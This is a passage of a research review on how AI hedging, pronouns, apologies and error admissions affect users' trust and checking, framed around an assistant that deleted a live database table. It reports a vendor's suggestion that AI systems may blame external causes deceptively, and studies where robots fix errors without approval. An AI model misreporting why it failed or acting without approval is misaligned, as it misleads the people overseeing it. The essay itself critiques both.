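| | First-person group, no hedge on the answer | First-person group, hedge on the answer | Impersonal group, no hedge on the answer | Impersonal group, hedge on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
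| Correct when the AI was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Correct overall | 73.6% | 75.7% | 69.4% | 70.3% |

An impersonal hedge on an answer significantly reduced agreement with it, by almost 14 points. A first-person hedge reduced agreement by 6 points, which was not significant. Someone who saw only these results could make the same mistake in the opposite direction and recommend that chatbots avoid "I" when expressing doubt.

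Because the hedges were random, they also made people doubt some correct answers, as the table shows. The impersonal hedge increased accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong but reduced it by 12 when the AI was right. For the first-person hedge, the increase was 8 points and the reduction was 3. If a system hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, users would keep more of the gain and avoid more of the loss.

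The first-person and impersonal hedges differed in more than the pronoun. Some of the first-person hedges contained "I would guess", which sounds less committed than the "it seems like" in all of the impersonal ones. "I'm not sure" also describes the speaker, while "It's not clear" describes the evidence. To isolate the pronoun, an experiment would have to compare "I'm not sure" with "The system isn't sure", which differ only in their subject, as "Here's what I found" and "Here's what the system found" do.

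### Doubt about the speaker and doubt about the question

Most of the first-person hedge's benefit seems to have come from answers without a hedge. People who never saw hedges were right 63.9% of the time. People in the first-person group were right 73.6% of the time on unhedged answers and 75.7% on hedged ones, so adding the hedge to a particular answer made little difference. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges and 32.8% for the impersonal group.

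One explanation is that a program that repeatedly says "I'm not sure" seems less reliable in general, so its users start to check everything. If so, an admission such as "I deleted the wrong table" could make the engineer more careful with later commands, as people who see admissions as a warning hope. But the group may also have contained more careful people by chance. Even when the AI was right and didn't hedge, its members did slightly better than people who never saw hedges (92.2% compared with 88.5%), which either explanation could account for. Kim and colleagues don't report a test of these comparisons between groups.

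The participants' explanations give the carry-over idea some support. At the end, the researchers asked them when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% (roughly 19 people) attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% (roughly 7 people) in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting or unreliable information or to a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%). People who attribute uncertainty to the AI's limitations, rather than to a hard question, have a reason to doubt its next answer too.

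This distinction may be more useful for error reports than the pronoun itself. If the assistant misread the engineer's request, the engineer should distrust its other work, and "I misread the request" directs attention there. If someone had given the assistant the wrong database address, checking every later command would do less good than correcting the address. The engineer could tell which to do from an accurate statement of what went wrong, but a pronoun is at best a hint.

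A few participants were more cynical. One thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong", and others suspected it wanted to seem human or protect its credibility. The researchers note that such interpretations may not reduce overreliance. The comments also show that users can see a warning as an attempt by the AI or its makers to avoid blame.

### Does "I" strengthen whatever the sentence conveys?

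The results for "Here's what I found" and "I'm not sure" would be consistent if "I" made people take any message more seriously. Adding "I" would then make people trust a confident answer more and a doubtful one less. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar, that the first person strengthens a warning but might also amplify a positive message that the AI has no good reason to give. Neither experiment tested this hypothesis, because one used no doubtful answers and the other had no first-person version of a confident answer.

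There is little evidence for the hypothesis. The first-person hedge had somewhat larger average effects than the impersonal one, but the differences in reliance and accuracy could be due to chance. The 2024 result for medications is in the predicted direction, since "I" made confident answers seem more accurate. However, that result didn't appear in the reanalysis, the career result is in the opposite direction, and there was no effect across all topics. The effect may be missing because "Here's what I found" expresses too little confidence to amplify, but the hypothesis needs a definition of confidence that doesn't depend on the result.

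A good test would have four versions of each answer: "I'm sure", "The system is sure", "I'm not sure" and "The system isn't sure". Some answers would have to be wrong, and researchers would have to record what people did with each answer. If the hypothesis is correct, "I" should increase reliance on the sure answers and reduce it on the unsure ones. If "I" reduced reliance on both, or on neither, the hypothesis would be wrong.

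If the hypothesis is right, it is worrying for error reports, which often combine an admission with a reassurance. An assistant might write, "I deleted the wrong table, but I've restored it and I've checked the data." The "I" would strengthen both the warning and the reassurance, and the engineer might end up no more careful than before. A study that tested only the admission would miss this.

### Earlier work on message style

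Researchers studied the wording of computer messages long before current chatbots. Cohn and colleagues cite older research in which users said they could tell a computer wasn't like a person partly because it didn't call itself "I". They also mention that Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri advised developers to avoid personal pronouns, and describe an experiment by Qu and others (2022) in which users preferred a conversational agent's statements to be about "you" instead of "I". Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI called ShapeBot expressed its reasoning as "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", with weaker or stronger verbs, such as "thinks" and "knows". Both the pronoun and the strength of the verb affected how much people relied on ShapeBot. In marketing research, Oba and Berger (2022) found that "I feel like" is more persuasive than "It feels like", whereas for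 medical questions, the first-person hedge made people less likely to accept an answer. Both results are compatible with the idea that "I" strengthens the message, because "I feel like" recommends something, while "I'm not sure" warns against relying on it.

Older experiments often changed several human-like features at once, so it is hard to isolate the pronoun's effect. Cohn and colleagues describe one in which young adults used a customer service chatbot that either replied instantly and never referred to itself, or replied after a delay and used words such as "I" and "me". Participants found the second version more human-like and trusted it more, but the delay could have caused this as easily as the pronouns. The 2024 experiment separated "I" from the synthetic voice, and only the voice had a general effect.

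### Newer evidence on warmth and personal detail

A more recent experiment suggests that style may not affect reliance much when the content is persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested two features that companies build into chatbots, a warm manner and answers tailored to information the system has about the user. The 407 participants first made a budget decision based on an expert's opinion, then talked to an AI and could change their minds. In every version of the experiment, most of those who had approved the budget recommended by the expert rejected it after talking to the AI. Neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference to how often people changed their decisions, and neither had an indirect effect through trust.

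The experiment didn't vary "I", so it can't show what the pronoun does. It is still relevant because critics often argue that a more human style, whether through warmth or "I", increases trust and that trust increases reliance. The results cast doubt on the second step, since people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the AI's competence less but relied on it more. A company that wants to know whether a new style of error message makes its engineers careless would therefore have to look at what they approve, because asking them whether they trust the assistant could give the wrong answer.

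The medical experiment showed a similar split between opinions and behaviour. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw none, but rated its ability, honesty and goodwill about as highly. They also wanted to use it less, which gives companies a commercial reason to prefer impersonal hedges, or no hedges, even if first-person ones turn out to be better for users.

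These results are early, and the experiments that varied the pronoun used simulated systems. The medical answers date from mid-2023, and participants saw each answer once and couldn't ask a follow-up question. People who work with an assistant every day have their own experience of how often it is wrong, and may pay less attention to its phrasing. But a preference for one wording that is too small to notice in 20 minutes could matter over thousands of approvals.

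### Doubt before an answer and admission after an error

None of these participants read an admission of error. A hedge comes before the user acts and concerns the answer in front of them. If the assistant had written "I'm not sure this is the test database, but here is the delete command", the engineer could have checked the address and saved the table. An admission such as "I deleted the wrong table" can prevent only a later error, and only if the engineer applies the lesson to a different command.

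The two messages also differ in how informative they are. "I'm not sure" leaves open whether the answer is wrong, and in the medical experiment it was no guide to accuracy. An admission makes clear that an error happened, and the missing table confirms it. The engineer therefore has good reason to be careful even if the assistant says nothing. The wording may add little, or it may make the engineer less careful, because a frank admission can make the assistant seem honest and in control of the problem. A hedge carries less of this risk because it doesn't suggest that anybody has found the fault and dealt with it.

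When answers carried no hedge, people who had seen "I'm not sure" in other answers seemed to make fewer mistakes. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to the situation after an error, but the AI never admitted an error, and the researchers reminded participants only at the end that some of its answers might have been inaccurate. Testing whether people keep checking after they have seen an AI fail and admit the failure requires experiments in which the AI makes a mistake that the user knows about.

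## Apologies that accept blame: what users prefer and whether a chatbot can apologise

In experiments on apologies, people see a program make an error, such as a voice assistant putting the wrong item in a shopping basket or a chatbot citing an article that doesn't exist. The program then apologises in one of several ways. Most of these studies measure how people feel about the program afterwards, such as whether they like it and would use it again. People clearly prefer some apologies to others, but the apology they prefer may not be accurate about who was at fault.

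### Blaming itself or blaming the engineers

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), 37 people ordered items through five simulated voice assistants. Most were women, and the average age was 22. The researchers told them that a different team had developed each assistant. Each assistant once confused two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and corrected the mistake on the second attempt. One assistant then carried on without apologising. The other four apologised, either seriously or with a joke, and blamed either themselves or their engineers.

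The serious apology that accepted blame included the sentence "I confused the items because there are multiple items for this keyword". In the serious one that shifted blame, the assistant said that "the engineering team must have made an error" in an update the night before. In the joking version of this excuse, the assistant added that it sometimes didn't know what the engineers were doing "behind my back". Participants rated each assistant from 1 to 5.

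| Apology | Acknowledged the mistake as its own | Likeable | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, blames itself | 4.57 | 4.26 | 4.22 |
| Joking, blames itself | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.78 |
| Serious, blames the engineers | 2.16 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| Joking, blames the engineers | 1.92 | 3.49 | 3.64 |
| No apology | 2.54 | 3.81 | No significant difference from the others |

Participants most liked the assistant that apologised seriously and blamed itself. They also thought it more intelligent than the other three that apologised, although one of the four items on the intelligence scale was how responsible it seemed. They were more satisfied with its handling of the error than with that of the assistant that joked and blamed the engineers (4.12 compared with 3.43).

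The results for willingness to use an assistant again were different. Participants gave 3.81 to the assistant that didn't apologise and only 3.24 to the one that blamed the engineers in a serious tone. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that no apology is better than one that doesn't accept blame, but their data support this only when the apology is serious. On this measure, the joking apology that blamed the engineers was not significantly worse than no apology, and the best-liked apology was not significantly better.

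The experiment also can't show whether people disliked the engineering excuse because it blamed the developers or because it was a bad excuse. The real cause of each error was a word with two meanings, which the excuse didn't mention. Participants also saw the same kind of error from all five assistants, so they had good reason to doubt the story about an update. A fairer test would include a true statement that points to the developers, such as "My developers haven't given me a reliable way to tell these two items apart".

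### Explaining, sympathising or just saying sorry

In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice. The chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to Alice after she said she liked problem solving. Each time, participants chose between two apologies, both followed by the same correct answer.

The apologies came in three styles. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, for example that the chatbot hadn't accounted for the time zone. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the effects on Alice, such as confusion and inconvenience.

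Participants showed a modest preference for explanatory apologies, choosing them about 40% of the time, compared with 32% for empathic apologies and 28% for rote ones. These shares are calculated from the percentages that the researchers give for people's reasons. If people had no preference, each style would get a third. The explanatory apology won about 60% of the comparisons it appeared in, the empathic one 49% and the rote one 41%.

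Preferences also depended on the error. For the wrong reservation time, people preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one, and the empathic one to the rote one. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". For the invented citation, no differences were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that people have no settled idea of how to hold a chatbot to account for inventing a source, because humans rarely make that kind of mistake and then apologise for it.

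About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, while only 8% mentioned accountability. When people rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% of excuses or shifted blame. Most who chose the rote apology liked that it was short.

The complaint about excuses matters most for the biased career advice. The explanatory apology for that error referred to "my biased assumption" and traced it to stereotypes in "my training set". Some participants thought this deflected blame onto the data. But training data is a plausible cause of such an error, and a company chose that data. As with the voice assistants, people reacted badly to an explanation that named a cause outside the chatbot, though here the explanation was probably accurate.

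The same participants thought chatbots had little control over or responsibility for their own actions, rating them 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. To explain their ratings, 39% described chatbots as just code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them. One wrote that "the humans behind the AI are responsible". The researchers argue that people preferred the longer apologies partly because these matched their views about accountability. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 8% mentioned accountability and none of the apologies named a programmer or a company. The researchers ask how users would react to an apology that did.

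### Humanlike agents, machinelike agents and conflicting results

Whether self-blame helps may depend on how human the program seems. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021) describes an experiment in which 193 people made 40 investment choices with advice from an AI agent that let them down and then apologised. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the humanlike agent had a picture of a person and called itself "I", while the machinelike one had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. The agent either accepted full responsibility or partly blamed something external, such as abnormal conditions. The humanlike agent regained more trust by accepting full responsibility, while the machinelike one regained more by partly blaming the external cause.

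This suggests that "I made a mistake" and "the algorithm made a mistake" could have opposite effects on trust. But the picture changed along with the pronoun, so the result can't be attributed to "I" alone.

Kim and Song's later experiment, *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023), offers a possible explanation. It used a similar game with 150 people and varied whether they thought of an AI's abilities as fixed or improvable. Trust recovered most among those who thought of the abilities as fixed and read an apology that blamed an outside cause. This is sensible, because if a program can't learn, a fault it admits will recur, whereas unusual market conditions may pass. People may expect a humanlike agent to learn as a person would, and so find its self-blame more reassuring.

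A larger experiment did not find the same pattern. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave dubious advice about fish oil. The doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for not providing enough. Some participants saw a humanlike doctor on the screen and others an ordinary ChatGPT window.

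| Agent | Better apology in Kim and Song's investment game | Trust after the AI doctor blamed itself (1 to 7) | Trust after the AI doctor blamed the user (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | Blaming itself | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Machinelike | Blaming an outside cause | 3.96 | 3.49 |

Who got the blame made almost no difference to trust in the humanlike doctor. The ordinary chat window lost about half a point of trust when it blamed the user, although machinelike agents should do better by blaming an outside cause if Kim and Song's result holds generally. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, and they misreport Kim and Song as finding that humanlike agents do better by blaming something else. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the outside cause was the market in Kim and Song's study and the user in Chen and colleagues' study, since people may resent a program for blaming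 them but forgive it for blaming the market.

The engineer who lost the customer table might feel the same about "The command you approved deleted the table". A company that tested its error messages for user trust could end up removing any mention of the user's approval, even when that approval was an important part of what happened.

Trust also recovered only partly after the apology in this experiment. Average trust was 5.35 at the start, 3.19 after the bad advice and 3.88 after the apology. The apology may not account for all of that recovery, because every version also included either detailed new advice or emotional support, and no group went without an apology.

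Such conflicts are found across the field. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, reviewed 85 works from 2020 to 2023, 66 of them experiments with people. They conclude that the effects depend heavily on context, and they cite an earlier review of robot studies in which some attempts to repair trust did nothing or made matters worse. Pak and Rovira (2023) proposed a theory of why results vary in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*.

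The confusion arises partly because researchers use the same words for different things. Harland and colleagues list 12 components of an apology, including accepting responsibility, explaining, expressing regret, promising to reform and offering to repair the damage. They admit that even after a long search they can't define regret precisely, because other writers confuse it with saying "sorry" or with accepting responsibility.

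*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021) reports an experiment in which trust recovered significantly only when an agent expressed regret, and adding an explanation strengthened the effect. In a second experiment, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, an explanation did more than an apology, a denial or a promise to restore people's belief in a robot's integrity. But the robot's "explanation" was "I see that was the wrong serial number", which admits the error without giving a cause. If that statement were labelled an admission, the result would be evidence that a plain admission works better than an apology.

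### What counts as a successful apology

About a fifth of the works that Harland and colleagues reviewed were published in marketing and hospitality venues, where the aim is usually to keep the customer. Mahmood and colleagues mention research on services provided by humans in which recovering well from a mistake left customers more satisfied than before it. They also describe an experiment by Lee and others (2010) in which a robot brought the wrong drink. An apology did more for people's willingness to return, while a free drink did more for their immediate satisfaction. People who cared mainly about the quality of the service preferred the free drink.

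A shop can reasonably aim for satisfaction and willingness to return, but these ratings don't show whether people hold the right party responsible. They would be just as high if the developer, the deployer or the user had caused the error. The closest measure of this is Mahmood and colleagues' question about whether the assistant had acknowledged the mistake as its own. The answers show that participants noticed whom the assistant blamed, but not whether they agreed or whom they would have asked to fix the problem.

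A company that chose its wording by these ratings would have the voice assistant blame itself and not mention the engineers. This would often be polite and sometimes accurate, but if the engineers had released a careless update, the best-rated apology would hide their mistake. To test whether an apology misleads people, researchers would have to invent errors with a known cause, vary whom the apology blames, and ask participants who should answer for the damage and prevent the next error.

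In *The Apple Does Fall Far from the Tree*, Jensen, Albayram and colleagues (2019) examined whether users separate a system from its developers when trust needs repair. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, say research on how customers evaluate chatbot failures is still limited.

The preference studies also don't measure what users do after an apology satisfies them. In the story about the invented citation, Alice checks the reference and discovers that it is fake. The chatbot apologises and gives her another, and she replies, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" The new reference happens to be real, but she accepts it without looking it up. Experiments that record how much users check and rely on a chatbot's answers after an error can test whether real users become this careless.

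### The argument that a chatbot cannot apologise

P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz, philosophers who also worked on the study of Alice's chatbot, argue in *Chatbot apologies* that no chatbot can apologise in the full sense, however much people like the words. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, which he calls a categorical apology and which typically has 12 features. The person apologising acknowledges the facts and accepts responsibility, and has the standing to accept blame because the wrong was their own. They regret the wrong, feel an appropriate emotion such as guilt, and commit to making amends and not doing it again.

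A recorded message that apologises to callers for a delay has hardly any of these features. The philosophers think a chatbot's apology carries no more weight, even though it is longer and fits the occasion. In their example, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer from "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot immediately produced a sympathetic reply that included the sentence "Your trust is important to me", before the user had said what the answer was about. But Smith's list describes an ideal that many sincere human apologies also fall short of, so the argument so far shows only that chatbots don't make the best kind of apology.

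To argue for a stronger conclusion, the philosophers follow J. L. Austin in saying that "I apologise" performs an act, as an umpire's call does. The call changes the game rather than describing it, and it does so only because the speaker is the umpire. Someone who apologises likewise needs the right standing, and also needs to regard the wrong as their own. In the philosophers' view, a chatbot produces "I" only because its training text is full of it, and repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't create an attitude towards oneself. They think this would be true even if language models had something like beliefs about the rest of the world, as some other philosophers suspect they do.

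The philosophers argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry doesn't help users learn about the world, because it only adds to the fiction about the chatbot. They accept, for the sake of argument, that pretence can be useful with a chatbot's factual statements. A user who treats those statements as assertions can learn about the world, just as people use Orion's belt to find their way around the night sky without believing that there is a hunter there.

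The last part of the argument is moral. Someone who accepts an apology assumes that the other party is accountable and can credibly commit to behaving better. The philosophers argue that chatbots can't make the plans or sustain the long-term relationships that such a commitment requires, and that many of them keep nothing from earlier conversations. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justifiably or not. Even if a chatbot performed better after apologising, the improvement wouldn't show that it had changed its mind about anything.

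Some of these steps are weaker than others. The step about memory depends on the product, as the philosophers partly concede. Developers could, for example, have an agent save a note that stops it from repeating an error. The step about "I" is also open to challenge. Children learn the word from other people too, so learning it that way can't rule out first-person attitudes, and the philosophers need another reason to think that models lack them. They say that using pronouns correctly isn't the same as self-awareness, but that doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether a model is self-aware.

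It is harder to give a chatbot the standing to apologise. Harland and colleagues, who are much more optimistic about AI apologies, still say that a system can validly admit responsibility only if it caused the harm and is accountable, which they take to mean that it understands and controls its actions. The assistant that deleted the customer table meets the first requirement. A very capable agent might one day meet the second too, but it would still have no money or job to lose.

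### What the words can still do

The philosophers don't conclude that chatbots must never produce apologies. They mention the argument that chatbots should avoid first-person pronouns altogether, but accept that there may be practical reasons to keep them. If a chatbot apologised more strongly for graver mistakes, and declined to apologise when it had been right, users could learn something about what had happened from its apologies. An apology could also discourage people from relying on the chatbot for tasks it does badly, or be a credible sign that it will avoid similar errors.

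This fits what Harland and colleagues call the informative function of an apology. Someone who hears a good apology can work out where things went wrong and adjust their trust. They argue that an AI can provide this only if it can detect errors nobody reports, attribute the fault, explain the cause and adapt its behaviour. Only two of the 85 works they reviewed dealt with building or analysing such systems. In most experiments the researchers write the apology in advance, so its explanation is as good as they choose to make it. A real chatbot can generate a convincing but false explanation, and people who prefer apologies with explanations may prefer that apology too. Apologies that chatbots give on demand are even less informative.

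The philosophers mainly worry that users will be misled about who or what is responsible. There is some reason to doubt this, because the people who chose between apologies to Alice generally thought that chatbots had little responsibility. Those who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. It seems people can enjoy an apology without believing that anyone is sorry. But the participants gave these opinions on a questionnaire, and the philosophers point out that what people think on reflection may differ from how they react in the middle of a conversation.

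An assistant can give most of the useful information about an error without apologising. "I deleted the wrong table because I was connected to the live database" is a factual report that the engineer can check against the log. The philosophers' objection hardly applies to it, because they distinguish reporting on oneself from apologising to someone. The engineer can't check "I'm sorry" in the same way, and learns nothing from it about the database. "It won't happen again" is riskier, because the engineer may take it as a safeguard. Unless the assistant has changed something, somebody else has to prevent a repeat, for instance by taking away its permission to delete live data.

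## Whether people keep checking after an AI has admitted an error

An apology can please people without changing what they do next. Two 2026 experiments tested whether an apology makes people follow an AI's advice again after an error. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of the research, participants estimated either a weight or an attractiveness score, with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error and gave no apology, an apology alone, or an apology that explained the cause. For the AI, the cause was either internal (the tool did not yet support certain features of the image) or external (the information fed into it did not include similar images).

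The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's. A participant who first guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 from the adviser and settles on 75 has moved three quarters of the way, which gives a score of 0.75. After the error and the apology, scores fell by 0.45 on average for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. This participant would now settle on 66 kilograms with the AI and about 68 with the expert. The drop in reliance on the expert was about three quarters as large as the drop for the AI.

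A bare apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. Naming a cause restored some reliance, but only for the weight estimates, which have a right answer. For these, naming an external cause worked better than naming an internal one, as it had for the machinelike agent in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* Naming a cause had no significant effect on confidence, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have detected the change in reliance.

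The two causes are more similar than their labels suggest. Both describe something the tool can't do, and a lack of similar images is a lasting weakness that the developer might have prevented. A participant who learns of this weakness should rely on the AI less for unusual images and perhaps as much as before for ordinary ones. An average across all estimates can't show whether people treated the two kinds of image differently.

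OwnYourAI nevertheless recommends external causes for this kind of task. It adds that "deceitful" apologies, which blame something external when the fault is internal, might sometimes be permissible, for example to keep users of a navigation aid calm. This would be bad advice for the assistant that deleted the customer table. If it had picked the wrong database itself but blamed the connection settings, the engineer might rely on it more and would look for the fault in the wrong place.

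People reacted even more harshly to a computer in an older experiment. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a University of Wisconsin study in which 160 students forecast hospital room schedules with advice from a computer system or a human specialist. The students trusted both equally at first, but after seven of the 14 trials they received faulty advice. Their use of the computer then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while their use of the specialist fell by only about 5%.

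*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) is less conclusive. It looked at cases where an AI contradicted something a participant was at least 90% sure of and the participant hardly changed their belief. The researchers treated these as obvious AI mistakes from the participant's point of view. Participants changed their beliefs on the next task in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of others. But people with firm opinions may change them less often anyway, and the evidence was mixed once the researchers added statistical controls.

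### When reliance should return

Most of this research treats a return of trust as a success, which makes sense only if the AI deserves that trust. If an error shows that a system is weak at a task, people should rely on it less for that task until somebody has fixed the cause or the system has shown that it can do the work.

A calculation shows how much one error can matter. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant is good at deletions and gets 1% of them wrong, and a 10% chance that it is poor at them and gets 20% wrong. Then it deletes the customer table. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is poor is now

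(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.69.

The chance that the assistant's next deletion will be wrong has risen from about 3% to 14%, so the engineer should check it closely. "I'm sorry" doesn't change this estimate if the assistant would say it whether it was good or bad at the task. It would take about 14 correct deletions in a row, each confirmed by someone, to bring the estimate back to about 3%. Removing the assistant's access to live data would reduce the risk faster, because the assistant could not repeat the error.

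The engineer doesn't have to distrust everything else the assistant does. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, consider cases in which a person and an AI are good at different things, so the person has to work out when to trust the AI. An assistant may be poor at telling databases apart but very good at explaining code. A single rating of trust before and after an apology would hide the difference between those tasks.

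### Repeated errors and repeated apologies

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises could repair people's trust in a robot that kept making mistakes. None had fully restored trust by the third error, according to the university. Esterwood concludes that researchers need better repair strategies, and that robots should master a new task before they try to win back people's trust. The second recommendation matters more for oversight, because people are right not to believe a third apology from a robot that keeps failing.

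Even a first apology doesn't reliably repair trust. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counts three earlier robot studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they didn't, and one in which an apology damaged it.

Promising to improve is a riskier way to respond to an error. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite the same finding and say the drop was also larger than when the robot had not responded to its failure. In another study they cite, however, a promise to improve increased trust more than an explanation did. A company that measured trust immediately after the first error might therefore choose "It won't happen again" and see the larger loss of trust only after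 a second error.

Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six wooden-block-style puzzles with a robot arm. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on without the piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw all three kinds. The robot's response to the failures also varied.

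| Response to the failure | What the robot said | Who dealt with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| No awareness | Nothing | The participant, if they noticed |
| Partial awareness | "Something might have gone wrong with me", with an apology | The participant, at the robot's request |
| Full awareness | A specific admission, such as "I didn't fully close my gripper", with an apology | The robot |

Participants rated robots that acknowledged a failure, even vaguely, higher on trust and intelligence than robots that carried on as if nothing had happened. The difference was clearest when the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece. But in both cases the specific admission came with a repair, so its effect can't be attributed to the words alone. All the admissions used "I" or "me". The ratings don't show whether people watched the robot more closely afterwards.

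Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied. This is partly reasonable, because a person who knows that the gripper is loose can watch it. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a similar pattern among logistics professionals, who trusted an imperfect planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. But a third identical failure also shows that the first two admissions did not lead to a repair. The engineer should be more worried if the assistant says "I was connected to the wrong database" for a third time, even if they are used to it.

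Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite a finding that could cause trouble for oversight: robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. Acting without approval may be harmless with a puzzle piece, but an assistant that tries to restore the customer table without asking is taking another action on the live database just after showing that it may not know which database it is using.

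Few of the robot studies record whether people follow a robot or override it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes one that did, a simulated emergency in which a robot led people out of a building. Fewer people followed the robot when it tried to repair trust after violating it than when it tried during the violation. The timing of a message can therefore affect behaviour, but following the robot is only a good outcome if it leads people to safety.

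### How long people stay careful

An admission may still be useful if it makes people check the next piece of work more carefully. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which people worked with an agent on tasks that sometimes contained silent defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects on the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

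The sample is small, at 35 tasks. If the tasks were independent, a difference at least this extreme would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but one unusually careful person could affect the results of several tasks. The paper calls the evidence suggestive. Also, although admitting a failure makes it visible, a visible failure isn't the same as an admitted one.

If the result holds, people relax far too soon. The engineer in the earlier calculation had reason to stay careful for about 14 correct deletions, but these participants seem to have relaxed after a single correct task. They often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct that confidence. Those who did find a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more without typing. A company would probably learn more by looking for such pauses in its own records than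 by asking engineers how careful they had been.

People may also check more effectively if they know where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared different ways of flagging doubtful parts of an AI's answers. When the flags marked uncertain relations, participants made an average of 0.34 web searches for wrong answers and 0.16 for correct ones, and clicked on more links when the AI was wrong. There was no significant difference for participants who saw no flags or saw flags on individual tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates. Even with relation flags, participants probably didn't search the web for most wrong answers.

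A specific admission could direct attention in the same way. An engineer who reads "I confused the test database with the live one" knows to check every command that involved either database, but "I made a mistake" gives no clue where to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reaches a similar conclusion about warnings. General reminders that an AI can be wrong had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

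### The errors that an AI doesn't admit

An assistant can admit only the errors it detects, and users may assume that its other outputs are correct. Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and it admits 6 of the errors but not the other 4. The table assumes that users choose at random which of the 94 outputs without an admission to check, and that checking an output always reveals any error in it.

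| What the user checks | Number of checks | Admitted errors caught | Silent errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the assistant admits | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The admitted errors and half of the rest | 53 | 6 | 2 on average | 8 on average |
| Everything | 100 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Checking only the admitted errors is efficient, because every check finds something. The remaining 94 outputs contain 4 errors, so the user needs about 23 checks to find each one, and people would understandably stop. But an output with no admitted error still has about a 4% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% across all outputs, and that is far too high if the outputs are commands on a live database.

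Admissions can increase the number of errors a user catches even if they make the user careless. A user who had no admissions and checked 50 outputs at random would catch 5 errors on average, including 2 of the 4 silent ones. A user who checked only the 6 admitted errors would catch all 6 but none of the silent ones. Whether the second user is better off depends on how much damage the silent errors do. They may well do more than the admitted ones, since nobody is trying to repair them.

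The user can do better than checking at random if an admission reveals the cause of an error. Suppose 3 of the 4 silent errors are among 20 outputs that used the same wrong database address. Checking those 20 would catch 3 errors, while 47 random checks would catch 2 on average. The useful part of the wording would be the mention of the address, so "The command used the wrong database address" would help as much as "I used the wrong database address."

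### Approvals and interruptions at work

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes but viewed guidance to check results more favourably. The 75% may include people who check only occasionally, and the survey can't show whether people found the errors.

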